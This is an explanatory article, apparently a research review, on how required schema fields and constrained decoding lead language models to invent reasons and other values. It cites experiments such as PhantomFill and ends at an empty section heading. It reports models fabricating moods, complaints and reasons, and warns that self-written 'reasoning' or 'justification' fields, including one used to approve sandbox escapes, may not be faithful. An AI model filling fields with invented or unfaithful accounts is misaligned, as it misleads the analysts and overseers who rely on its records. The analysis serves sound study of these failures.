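# Fabricated reasons in required fields, and formats that let a language model answer "unknown"

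## What goes wrong when a form demands a reason the model does not have?

Developers often have a large language model fill in a form, a fixed set of named fields that each accept a certain kind of value, so that its output can go into databases and other software. Often one field is meant to hold a reason. A phone company may want to know why a customer left, or an insurer why a clerk refused a claim. A firm that lets a model run commands on its computers may want to know why the model ran them. When nobody has given the reason, or the model cannot tell what led to its own action, it still has to fill in the field, and it will often write a reason that merely sounds right.

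### A cancellation without a reason

Suppose that a phone company receives this message:

> Hello, please cancel my mobile plan from 1 March. My account number is 48213. Thank you, Dana

The company's software passes the message to a language model along with a form of three fields, `account_number`, `end_date` and `cancellation_reason`, and the model has to fill in all three. For `cancellation_reason` the form accepts four answers: "too expensive", "missing feature", "poor support" and "switched to a competitor". Dana gave the number and the date but no reason, and none of the four answers means "the customer didn't say". The model may well return this:

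```
{
  "account_number": "48213",
  "end_date": "1 March",
  "cancellation_reason": "too expensive"
}
```

Every field has a permitted value, so the software accepts the record. Dana never mentioned money.

The last line comes from the way a language model writes. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including its own output, to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one of the likely ones and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Once the model has written `"cancellation_reason":` and an opening quotation mark, the most likely continuation is a reason for cancelling. In many systems, the software also blocks any token that the form doesn't allow (constrained decoding), so the model can only give one of the four answers.

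A *schema* is a machine-readable description of a form, and text that follows one is called *structured output*. Most structured output uses JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. In JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, a field is optional unless the developer lists it as required, according to the *object* page of the official reference. But OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, which makes the model's answer follow the schema, works only if every field is required, so a developer who wants to let the model leave a field blank has to add *null* to its permitted values.

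A null value marks a field as present but empty. The software company dottxt advises developers to distinguish null, which means "we asked, but the answer is unknown", from a missing field, which means that nobody asked or that the question did not apply.

A field like `cancellation_reason`, whose value must come from a fixed set, is a *closed list*, or *enum*. JSON Schema's *Enumerated values* gives the example of a street light that must be red, amber or green, then adds null for a light that is off. A closed list allows null only if the developer includes it, and the phone company's developer did not.

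A *tool call* is a form that sets off an action. The model names a piece of software and fills in the values it needs to run. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a weather tool with one required field, the location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude may ask where the user is, or it may fill in "New York, NY". Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely to ask, while its Sonnet models in particular may guess. Unlike the phone company, which will see nothing odd in "too expensive", a user in Leeds will notice a forecast for New York.

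OpenAI warns developers that the model always tries to fit the schema, "which can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to the schema. The problem is harder to catch with Dana's message, because it is the kind of message the form is for and it contains two of the three answers.

### Reasons in the world and the model's own reasons

Dana's reason for leaving is a fact about the world, which Dana knows and the company could ask about. Anyone who doubts the record can read the message and see that it gives no reason.

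Reasons of this sort are often missing from the documents a model works from. Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, used a language model to find out why patients had stopped taking diabetes drugs or statins, which lower cholesterol. They identified patients who had stopped buying a drug and had the model search the case histories that doctors wrote in the following year. Of 24,040 histories in the diabetes group, 625 (2.6%) contained both a relevant drug and a reason for stopping it, as did 233 of 27,290 (0.9%) in the statin group. Many of the histories searched were probably about something else, so a count by patient is fairer. About 9% of the diabetes patients and 2.5% of the statin patients had a usable reason in any of their histories. A form that required a reason for every case history would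 have made the model invent one in well over nine cases out of ten. The researchers' list of reasons included "Indeterminate", and their list of who had made the decision included "Unspecified".

Now suppose the phone company also lets the model close accounts, through a tool call with a required field named `reasoning`. The model closes Dana's account and writes "Customer asked to cancel from 1 March". This time nothing is missing from the input, because Dana did ask. But the field is for the model's own reason, and we can't tell from Dana's message whether the request led the model to close the account. That depends on the calculation inside the model. Perhaps a badly worded instruction earlier in the input would have made the model close the account of anyone who wrote in that day.

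*Logging What AI Agents Do in Salesforce* (Pingili, 2026) recommends a required `reasoning` field for models that work in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. In Pingili's example, a model closes a support case, and a week later the customer calls to ask why. With the required field, the log might record that the model closed the case because the customer's last message was "Thanks, that solved it, you can close this out". Anyone can open the case and check whether the customer wrote those words, but the case file can't confirm that they influenced the model, because it would look the same whether or not they did.

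Pingili justifies the field by saying that it captures the reasoning at the moment of decision, with no reconstruction afterwards. The order of the fields weakens this argument. In Pingili's schema the new status comes before the reasoning, and OpenAI's software has the model write fields in the order of the schema, so the model writes "Closed" first and the reason second. The model may have reasoned about the decision earlier, in a *reasoning trace* (text that a model writes for itself before its final answer), but the log would not show whether it did.

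The remedies also differ. For Dana's reason, the company can add a "not stated" option or write back and ask. Neither does much for the model's own reason, which somebody has to test by changing the message or the instructions and seeing whether the model still closes the account. A *faithful explanation* names what actually caused the output, but a merely plausible one can read just as well. A field's name often doesn't show which kind of reason it is for. For example, `refusal_reason` refers to a fact in the file if a clerk refused the claim, but to a self-report if the model refused it.

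### What counts as fabrication

A *fabrication* is a specific value, stated as fact, that neither the input nor anything else available to the model supports. It can still be true by chance. Even if Dana did leave over the price, "too expensive" was a fabrication, because the model had no more support for it than for the other three answers.

Usman (2026) built an experiment on this idea in *PhantomFill*. Models received support tickets that listed details such as the call's length and priority, but had only a note that nobody had transcribed the audio in place of the customer's words. The form required the customer's mood, the main complaints and a quotation. Because the evidence was missing, any concrete answer was a fabrication, and no judge was needed to identify it. None of these fields calls for a reason, but the set-up is otherwise close to Dana's message. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 filled in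 a mood in all 20 trials. It inferred that the customer was "frustrated" from "priority: high, prior contacts: 3".

A *reasonable inference* needs evidence about the case itself. People who have already called three times may usually be frustrated, but the ticket shows only that this customer belongs to that group, and the field was about this customer in particular. If Dana had added "Please tell me how to move my number to my new provider", the model could fairly have entered "switched to a competitor", although Dana never said so explicitly.

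Šuvalov and colleagues relied on inferences like that. Many doctors had noted only that a drug "caused diarrhea" or "had no effect", without mentioning that the patient had stopped taking it. Because the prescription data showed that the patient had stopped buying the drug, the researchers counted the complaint as the reason. The patient might have stopped for another reason, but the inference rests on two separate facts about that patient.

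The evidence is thinner in *CARRE* (2026), where a model uses account features to pick the likely reason that a customer seems about to leave. For instance, customers who have internet service but no technical support or online security get a label for a lack of support. *CARRE* describes its labels as "not expert-validated causal diagnoses". That caveat makes them *labelled guesses*, but if someone copied them without it into a database column headed "reason for leaving", they would be very hard to tell from fabrications.

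A labelled guess about Dana, such as "not stated, possibly price", would do little harm because a reader can see that it is a guess, but a closed list of four answers doesn't allow one. In Usman's tickets, GPT-5.5 always invented a mood, which it had to choose from a closed list. The quotation field in the same form accepted any text, and there the model never invented a quotation and wrote "no quote available" instead.

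A model may still fabricate without a hedge when the format leaves room for one. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on writing code, where they were free to add a warning, and confident fabrication was the most common kind of hallucination for every model. The three models that hallucinated least hedged 29% of their hallucinations, while the two oldest models hedged only 4%.

An *honest error* is different again, because the message contains the evidence and the model misreads it. If Dana had written "The price was fine, but nobody ever answered my calls" and the model had entered "too expensive", a better model or a second pass could correct the mistake. Neither could find a reason in the message Dana actually sent, because it doesn't give one. *HAD* (2025), a scheme for classifying hallucinations, makes a similar distinction for facts in general. It separates statements that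 established knowledge can refute, such as a wrongly recalled fact, from fabrications, which nobody can verify.

### Whom an invented reason misleads

A wrong entry like Dana's matters little until the company counts the entries. Suppose 1,000 customers cancel, 400 of them state a reason, and 100 of those 400 (25%) blame the price. The model still has to pick a reason for the other 600. If it picks "too expensive" for half of them, the company's table will show 400 price complaints out of 1,000, or 40%, and a manager who reads it may cut prices. The table doesn't separate the 100 customers who complained about the price from the 300 who gave no reason.

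No such count exists for invented reasons in particular, but Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how errors in model-written labels of all kinds affect later analysis. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with state-of-the-art models, and for half with smaller models. The errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones. Invented reasons could plausibly hide real effects too. If customers in one region are leaving because of poor support and most of them don't say so, guesses spread evenly across all regions could make the difference too small to detect.

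Some entries come from a fixed rule rather than a guess. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot fill. Unless the schema supplies a default, the model must write a hash sign in a text field and choose the first permitted value from a closed list. An analyst will notice a column of hash signs, but a value from the list looks like a real answer. Dana would be recorded as having left over the price only because "too expensive" is first on the list.

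In Pingili's scheme, support staff open the log of a model's own reasons to answer an angry customer, and compliance officers can draw reports from it. Pingili also advises developers to reject any tool call that lacks the `reasoning` field and have the model try again. This makes gaps in the log rare, but a completed field doesn't show that the model had a reason to report.

Someone who receives an approval request has to decide on the spot. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes the tool that Codex, the company's programming agent, uses to run commands on a user's computer. Commands normally run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. To run a command outside the sandbox, the model sets a flag and explains in one sentence, in a field called `justification`, why the command should run. The schema does not strictly require this field, and the model is supposed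 to use it only for such requests. A person who reads "Needed to install the project's dependencies" and clicks yes has approved the command partly because of that sentence, before there is any result to check it against.

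## How does a required field turn a missing reason into an invented one?

The software that enforces a schema only rules out answers, and the model writes the reason. If the software rules out "unknown", the model gives an answer it considered less likely, and which one it gives depends largely on the surrounding text.

### How the software rules out "unknown"

JSON Schema (2025), the project behind the schema language, describes dottxt's method of constrained decoding. Before the model starts writing, the software works out every path through the form that the schema permits. At each step it discards every token that would leave those paths, whatever probability the model gave it. For example, if the model has just written `"name":` and the value has to be text, the software discards any token that would start a number, a list or a nested object, and picks from the rest.

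The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so they have to be rescaled. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the formula. If p(v) is the probability that the model gave to token v, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

and the new probability of a blocked token is 0.

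Take a message like Dana's and a shorter list of permitted reasons: "price", "service" and "moved". To keep the sums simple, let each answer be a single token. Suppose that the model, if it could write anything, would most likely write "unknown":

| Next token | Model's probability | After the software removes "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.70 | 0 |
| "price" | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "service" | 0.10 | 0.33 |
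| "moved" | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The probabilities of the three allowed answers add up to 0.30, and dividing by that total raises "price" from 0.15 to 0.50. "Price" is now the most likely answer, and nothing in the output shows that the model had given "unknown" the highest probability.

The rescaling keeps only the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed answers. If the model had given "unknown" a probability of 0.997 and the other three answers 0.0015, 0.0010 and 0.0005, the last column would be the same. The sum over the allowed answers (0.30 in one case, 0.003 in the other) would distinguish the two cases, but the finished record contains only the chosen answer.

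If the software draws a token at random in proportion to the new probabilities, about half of the customers who wrote such a message end up under "price". If it always takes the most likely token, a setting known as *greedy decoding*, all of them do.

Answers usually span several tokens, but the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the list also contains "not enough coverage", and the model's most likely answer is "not stated". The software allows "not" because a permitted answer begins with it, then blocks "stated", which leaves "enough" as the only option. Because the two answers share a first word, the record now shows a complaint about coverage, to which the model may have given almost no probability at the start.

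### When the schema is only a request

Many systems don't use the filter. The developer puts the schema in the prompt, asks for JSON and has software check the result afterwards. With this setup, the model can write "unknown", leave the field out, or reply in plain sentences that Dana gave no reason.

In practice, models rarely leave a field out. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt and checked 3,997 attempts to follow it. Of these, 1,126 failed, mostly because the model had wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or written too much text. Verma's classifier attributed none of the failures to a missing field, although stripping the formatting marks revealed one. Only eight failures came from a value outside a fixed list of options. The models were answering questions from two standard test sets with the source text supplied,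 so they usually had something to enter, and Verma didn't check whether the entries were right. The study therefore measured how closely models follow a schema that nothing enforces, but not how often they invent values to do so.

Models behave this way because their developers train them to follow requested formats. A prompt that lists "price", "service" and "moved" as the permitted answers can lower the model's own probability for "unknown" from the table's 0.70 to almost nothing before any software is applied. The record is the same as before, but the model's probabilities may no longer show any doubt either.

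Systems that use the filter often also show the model the schema. For example, Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software inserts the tool's schema into the model's prompt. In strict mode, a filter then blocks any output the schema doesn't allow.

A filled-in form is weak evidence that its contents are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. These scores reflect errors of every kind, including misreadings.

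### What vendors tell developers

According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and if the prompt gives too little context, the model answers mainly from its training data. On Dana's form, the model would then fill in a reason people commonly give for leaving a phone company.

Google's remedy is to make such fields *nullable*, so that they accept null. Its guide shows a week's weather forecast that gives no wind speed for Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. The wind field is required but nullable, and in the sample output the model enters null on all three days. The forecast also gives no humidity for Wednesday, and because that field is optional, the model leaves it out. This is an illustration, not a test, but it shows that a field can be required and still have no value. The guide also warns that a schema with many optional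 fields can cause an error, and suggests using fewer. A developer who follows that advice without making the fields nullable will end up with more fields the model has to fill.

OpenAI promises that with Structured Outputs, developers needn't worry about the model omitting a required field or returning a value outside a closed list. This promise covers only the form of the answer. For input that doesn't fit the schema, OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a particular sentence, which works only if the schema allows them. On Dana's form, the filter would block both because neither is among the four permitted answers.

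The guide's own example of an optional field has a related problem. The field is a temperature unit whose type can be text or null, but its list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so null would still fail. A developer who copies the pattern should test whether null is accepted.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that blocks tokens as explained above, and warns that without it Claude might leave out required fields. Unlike OpenAI's version, this mode allows optional fields, so the phone company could take `cancellation_reason` off the list of required fields and keep the guarantee for the rest.

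Like Sonnet, Claude's smaller Haiku models may guess. In July 2026, Anthropic's guide to defining tools included a note that Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", but the note was gone by November.

A model can ask for a missing value only if it is free to reply in words. Anthropic lets developers force Claude to call a particular tool, and on models that accept this setting, the response starts with the tool call, with no message to the user or reasoning trace before it. If the tool has a required field that the user's request doesn't cover, the model can't ask about it before filling it in. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject forced tool calls with an error. For output in a fixed format, Anthropic points developers to structured outputs instead, where a required field raises the same problem.

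### What decides which reason the model writes

When the model can't answer "unknown", its answer depends on how it ranks the remaining options, and that ranking depends on all the text before the value. Researchers have measured several ways that text influences the ranking, one at a time. Nearly all the measurements come from tasks with a right answer, and none comes from a required field for a missing reason. The influences could well be stronger when the reason is missing, because the input contains no evidence to counter them.

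A field's name is part of the text that the model continues. Le tested the name's effect on primary-school maths problems, using a form with one field for the working and one for the answer. One version called the first field `steps`, and the other named it with a whole instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. The software forced the name into the output, and nothing else changed. Five of the seven models gave more correct answers with the long name, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 81% to 89%. The other two got worse, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. These were small models with freely available weights, and few developers would use a sentence as a field name, so an ordinary name could have a much smaller effect. The experiment does show that a name can change what a model writes, and that it is hard to predict whether the change will help.

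The closest case to a reason field is an anecdote in *An Action Is Not a Reason* (August 2026) from ConnectOnion, which develops a framework for building AI agents. An agent checking whether a machine was ready for release ran a command to identify the operating system. The form for the command had a `reason` field, where the model wrote that it needed to inspect the system "because the user asked me to verify release readiness". This only restated the request. ConnectOnion renamed the field `summary` and described it as a short action phrase. In a rerun of the same check, the model wrote "Check the operating system".

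This is one developer's observation of one task, and the description changed together with the name, so either change could have made the difference. The explanation is still plausible, because a field called `reason` encourages the model to write a sentence with "because" in it, and the user's request is the easiest source to draw on. The new entry also makes a smaller claim, which a reader can check against the command. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives similar advice. It recommends that developers who want a field to record why Claude is making a call request a short explanation or the supporting evidence. Requesting the model's thinking may lead it to refuse.

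A field's name can also contain an assumption, as `cancellation_reason` presupposes that the customer gave a reason. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. Models often answered correctly when asked whether such a concept existed, but were more likely to treat it as real when asked what it meant. The benchmark didn't use forms, but a model filling in a required `cancellation_reason` field likewise has to give the reason without first being asked whether there is one.

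Most schemas let a developer attach a short description of what belongs in a field. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how much weight models give these descriptions. The models had to sort 48 short workplace messages into four types, according to whether the writer put the conclusion or the reason first or left one of them out. The types had invented names such as "tomil", so a model without the definitions could do little better than guess. Lin put the correct definitions in the main instructions and the wrong ones in the field's description.

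GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 52.5% to 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must mostly have followed the wrong definitions. GPT-4.1 lost only three percentage points, and GPT-5.4 lost none. A phone company that writes "never guess" in its instructions and "the customer's main reason for leaving" in the field's description has therefore given the model two instructions that can conflict, and which one is followed will depend on the model.

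Lin also added a required reasoning field before the type, and accuracy rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in all five tested model set-ups that had room to improve. This shows that what the model writes in one field affects what it writes in the next. In Pingili's Salesforce log, the decision comes first, so it influences the reason.

**Example values.** Developers often show the model a few completed forms. Anthropic places such examples in the prompt alongside the schema, as patterns for the model to follow. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites results from 2023 in which large models copied the patterns in their examples even when the examples were wrong, while small models largely ignored them. If the phone company's only example says "too expensive", the model will probably give that answer more often for customers like Dana. This evidence is old and indirect, and there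 seems to be no published count of how often models invent a value by copying it from an example.

**The order of the options.** Studies differ on how much the order of options affects a model's answers. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reversed the order of the labels shown to models. With greedy decoding, which removes chance, between 8.5% and 19.5% of the answers changed, and GPT-5.4 was the steadiest model. Reordering the worked examples changed more than 30% of answers for Llama 4 Maverick and two DeepSeek models. *GYROval* (2026) cites Brucks and Toubia, who tried 32 versions of a prompt and found that GPT-4, now an old model, chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time.

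By contrast, when *Maya a1* (2026) reordered the options for a newer model, gemma4-31b, at most 2.4% of its answers changed. But the model got at least 96.6% of those items right, so the text nearly always pointed clearly to one answer, and position hardly matters when it does. Dana's message doesn't point to any of the four reasons, so position can matter more. A developer can shuffle the list for each message to stop the guesses from piling up under whichever option comes first, but the answers will still be guesses.

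**Nearby details.** Models also pick up cues from facts that have little to do with the question. For example, a person's favourite colour can affect the job that the model gives them. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* and found it in 13 leading models of the time. Newer models aren't necessarily better, since a 2025 analysis cited in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found more leakage in larger models.

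Customer records are full of such details. If the software passes Dana's message to the model together with a line saying that her last bill went up by £4, the model becomes more likely to answer "too expensive", just as a line about three calls to the helpdesk makes "poor support" more likely. GPT-5.5 similarly read frustration into a ticket's priority and number of contacts. These errors are probably the hardest for a reviewer to spot, because a reason that fits the rest of the record looks more convincing than a random one.

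### Free text, minimum lengths and retries

A required text field distorts the model's output less than a closed list does, because nearly every token is allowed inside a text value. The sum of the allowed probabilities in the formula is therefore close to 1, and dividing by it changes almost nothing. If the model gives "not stated" a high probability, it can still write it. This fits the tickets in Usman's experiment, where GPT-5.5 invented moods but not quotations. A third field, which required a minimum number of complaints, fell in between, with inventions in 3 of 20 trials.

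A free-text field lets the model give an honest answer but doesn't make it do so, and some pressure to invent a reason remains. The filter still blocks null if the field accepts only text, and the field's name still suggests that there is a reason to give. *PhantomBench* found more fabrication on open questions about a non-existent concept, such as its uses or the origin of its name, than on questions about a date or place. One explanation it offers is that almost anything can pass as an answer to an open question.

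Developers sometimes set a minimum length to prevent empty or one-word reasons. If the minimum is 40 characters, a filter that supports such limits will block the closing quotation mark until the model has written 40 characters. "Not stated" has only 10. "The customer gave no reason for cancelling" has 42, so the model can still answer honestly if its answer is long enough. But if it starts with "Not stated" and has to continue, it may well go on to speculate about the reason.

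Some services can't enforce a minimum length while the model is writing. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, Claude's structured outputs don't support limits on text length. A February 2026 comparison by dottxt, a competitor, reports that Anthropic's development kit removes such limits from the schema, writes them into the field's description and checks the finished answer. The model then receives the limit as an instruction, and the software has to handle any answer that is too short.

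When a model's output fails a check, the software usually asks the model for another attempt, often with the error message attached. This is called a *retry loop*. Google recommends checking the output and retrying when a developer can't define the schema in advance. Pingili's rule of rejecting any tool call without a `reasoning` field is another example.

A retry loop can have exactly the same effect as the filter. Suppose the model that gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70 can write anything, but the software accepts only "price", "service" or "moved". If each attempt is a fresh draw with the same probabilities, and the loop runs until an answer passes, the accepted answers will be "price" in 50% of cases, "service" in 33% and "moved" in 17%, as in the table. This takes an average of 3.3 attempts. With a limit of four attempts, 76% of the messages would get one of the three reasons and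 24% would have no record.

Real retries probably produce a passing answer sooner, because the error message changes the model's probabilities. In Verma's tests, the model received the error and had up to three more attempts. All 475 first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it had wrapped them in formatting marks. After one error message 240 passed, and by the end 451 had. The remaining 24 all failed because a text was too long. The model was right to correct these errors of form, but a check on form also rejects an honest "unknown" and sends the same kind of message telling the model to change its answer.

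Unlike the filter, a retry loop lets the model write "unknown" before rejecting the answer. The phone company can count how many customers first came out as "unknown" only if it keeps the failed attempts, because the accepted records will list "price" for them instead.

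## How often do models fill a field they cannot answer, and does an "unknown" option stop them?

Most tests of structured output can't answer these questions, because the input always contains what the form asks for. For example, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 models on 995 workplace messages in *LLMStructBench* and made sure that each message contained every required value, so an empty field was always a mistake.

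The most direct measurement is *PhantomFill*, the experiment in which Usman gave models support tickets without a transcript. Its main part used social-media posts and varied only the answer format.

### One question in three formats

Usman generated 40 posts on subjects such as health, city policy and personal finance. Each post came with counts, for instance 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Since they had no replies to read, Usman counted any specific description as a fabrication.

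In the free-text version, a model answered in two to four sentences and could say it had seen no replies. Another version was a form with an unknown option in every field, which was "insufficient_evidence" in the closed lists and null elsewhere. The strictest version removed those options and required a mood from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. Usman put the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it with a filter, so a model could still break the format and reply in prose.

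A model that always answers "unknown" would do well on such posts, so Usman added controls that contained the evidence. Some posts came with three replies that agreed with each other, and some tickets came with the transcript. Given the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials.

Usman reports two rates. The *Coerced Fabrication Rate* is the share of trials in which a model invents values when the form has no unknown option. The *Escape Utilization Rate* is 100% minus the fabrication rate when the form has that option, and Usman uses it to show how often a model takes it. A reply that breaks the format without inventing anything improves both rates. One invented value seems to be enough for a whole form to count as fabricated, because GPT-5.5 had a 100% fabrication rate on the tickets even though it never invented a quotation.

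The table shows how often each model fabricated on the social-media posts, as a percentage of 40 trials (53 for Opus in the two forms).

| Model | Free text | Form with unknown option | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
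| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The format had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5. The model described a reaction in one of its 40 free-text answers, in none of the forms with an "unknown" option, and in all 40 forms without one. In the forms without the option, for example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The posts and the question stayed the same, so the format must have caused the change.

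The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behaved differently. They had already fabricated in 65% to 100% of their free-text answers, so the form could raise their rates by at most 35 percentage points. All nine fabricated in 100% of trials without the "unknown" option and in 60% to 100% of trials with it. Gemma 4 26B's rate fell from 100% without the option to 60% with it, so Usman's statement that all nine models ignore the option is too strong for that model.

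Of Anthropic's three models, Sonnet fabricated in at least 90% of trials in every format, while Opus rarely fabricated in any. When the form had no unknown option, Haiku refused to fill it in in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly, so it never fabricated. When the form offered the option, Haiku fabricated in 58% of trials, so adding the option made its data worse.

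Opus also refused to fill in the form without the "unknown" option in 39 of 53 trials. Software that expects JSON will treat a prose refusal as a crash, so Usman counts it as a drawback of honesty. Only GPT-5.5, using the form with the "unknown" option, produced no fabrications or broken formats.

On the tickets, GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of free-text trials, 0% of trials with an "unknown" option and 100% of trials with a form that lacked one, over 20 trials each. None of the Claude models fabricated on the tickets in any format. Even Sonnet, which had invented a crowd's reaction nine times out of ten, refused all 20 forms that had no "unknown" option. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a field named `reason` that explained the problem. Usman suggests that training makes models more careful about attributing words to one customer than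 about summarizing a crowd's reaction. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but the results show that a model's fabrication rate on one kind of form can be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

An unknown option can also lead models to abstain on questions they can answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true/false questions led models to abstain on 34.5% of them, including many they had answered correctly before.

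### When a filter enforces the form

A schema in a prompt is only a request, so the models may just have been complying with it. Usman therefore repeated the test on the posts with constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible, using five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without an "unknown" option, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. With the option, all five fabricated in every trial.

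None of the five models ever used the option for the mood, the themes or the quotation. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B used it 12 times between them in a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was. A typical form gave the mood as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written and then entered "insufficient_evidence" for the controversy. Usman concludes that the models decline the option where it would mean giving up an answer. The counts show that two of the models could produce the option, but not why those models didn't use it in the other fields.

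Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, ran the closest independent test and got a less extreme result. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose a tool for a user's request from a list of ten, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The test items came from the MetaTool benchmark. In 200 of them, the list lacked the right tool, so "None" was correct. The filter allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

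In English, the smallest model answered "None" correctly 65% of the time when it could write freely and 35.5% of the time under the filter. Lee tested each model in English and Korean, and the filtered version did clearly worse in four of the six combinations of model and language and clearly better in none. When a suitable tool was on the list, though, the filter made all three models more likely to pick it. The filter shifted the models towards naming a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

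When the unknown option was right, Lee's models chose it ("None") in 35% to 64% of cases, while Usman's never chose it in the three main fields. Lee's prompts told the models when to answer "None" and included two worked examples with that answer, which Lee warns inflates the rates. The tasks also differ, since Lee's models were choosing a tool and Usman's were filling in fields such as mood. But Lee's largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so small models under a filter do sometimes choose an unknown option.

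### When an instruction forbids guessing

Usman tested six models with an instruction not to infer the mood and to say explicitly when no data on reactions existed. In free text, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. In the form without an unknown option, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without the instruction.

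The instruction cut the rate from 100% to 0% for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The model entered null in every field, although the form didn't allow null. Constrained decoding would have blocked those answers, so a developer who switched it on could lose the benefit of the instruction without noticing.

Each model had only ten trials in this part of the study, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The free-text figures also come from an earlier version of the task, so the 4% in free text and the 100% in the form were measured in different experiments.

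### Closed lists and free text

The most useful result for reason fields is the contrast between the fields on the tickets. GPT-5.5 invented a mood, which had to come from a closed list, in all 20 forms, complaints in 3 and a free-text quotation in none. The model, the ticket and the form were the same, so the difference lay in what each field asked for and what it would accept. (The abstract of the study claims that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", which the study's own count contradicts.)

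A field for a reason is usually free text. If the phone company let the model write Dana's reason in its own words, a model like GPT-5.5 would have a good chance of entering "the customer gave no reason", even without an unknown option in the schema.

Models may invent reasons more often than quotations. A reason is easier to piece together from circumstances, as GPT-5.5 did with the customer's frustration, while an invented quotation is obviously false because it isn't in the transcript. The complaints field is probably a better comparison than the quotation field, because a complaint is often why a customer leaves. GPT-5.5 invented complaints in 15% of forms, although requiring a minimum number may have raised that figure. The rate of zero for invented quotations comes from only 20 trials, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

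The protection also depends on the model. In the filter test, the small open-weight models typically invented a quotation even though the field accepted both null and a disclaimer. In plain prose, with no form to fill in, 11 of the 13 models fabricated in more than half of their answers, although they could have written that they didn't know.

Free text can also postpone the problem. The company wants to count reasons, so someone has to sort the answers into categories later. If a model sorts them and the categories are still price, features, support and competitor, it has to put "the customer gave no reason" under one of them.

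### How far to trust PhantomFill

Usman worked alone, and there seems to be no published replication. For the posts, 40 fabrications out of 40 imply a true rate of at least 91%, so chance is not the main concern. Whether the rates apply elsewhere is much less certain, because the posts and tickets are synthetic, template-based and all in English, and they cover only two subjects. Real customer messages contain more varied evidence, and a form usually has many fields that the model can answer.

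The definition of a fabrication is also strict for the posts, because a model that inferred the mood and left everything else blank could count as fabricating. A count of 12,400 likes is some evidence of how people reacted to that post, so "positive" might pass as a weak inference. Nothing in the post supports a list of themes or a quotation, however, and GPT-5.5 did invent themes as well.

The trial count for the filter test is also inconsistent, since Usman reports 203 trials but five models with 40 trials each make 200. The other three may belong to Gemma 4 E4B, which Usman excluded because it mostly returned nothing under the filter. Three trials wouldn't change the result, but the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the text carefully against the data.

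Usman reached the commercial models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's command-line programs, which can add their own instructions. Usman argues that any added instructions would have made the effect look smaller, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this. Both companies have since released newer models, and the three Claude models differed enough that it is risky to guess how a new one would behave.

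No field in the experiment required a reason. The fields covered moods, themes, complaints, quotations and levels of controversy, all facts about other people. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about a reason like Dana's, and none about a model's account of its own action.

### Blank fields and tool calls

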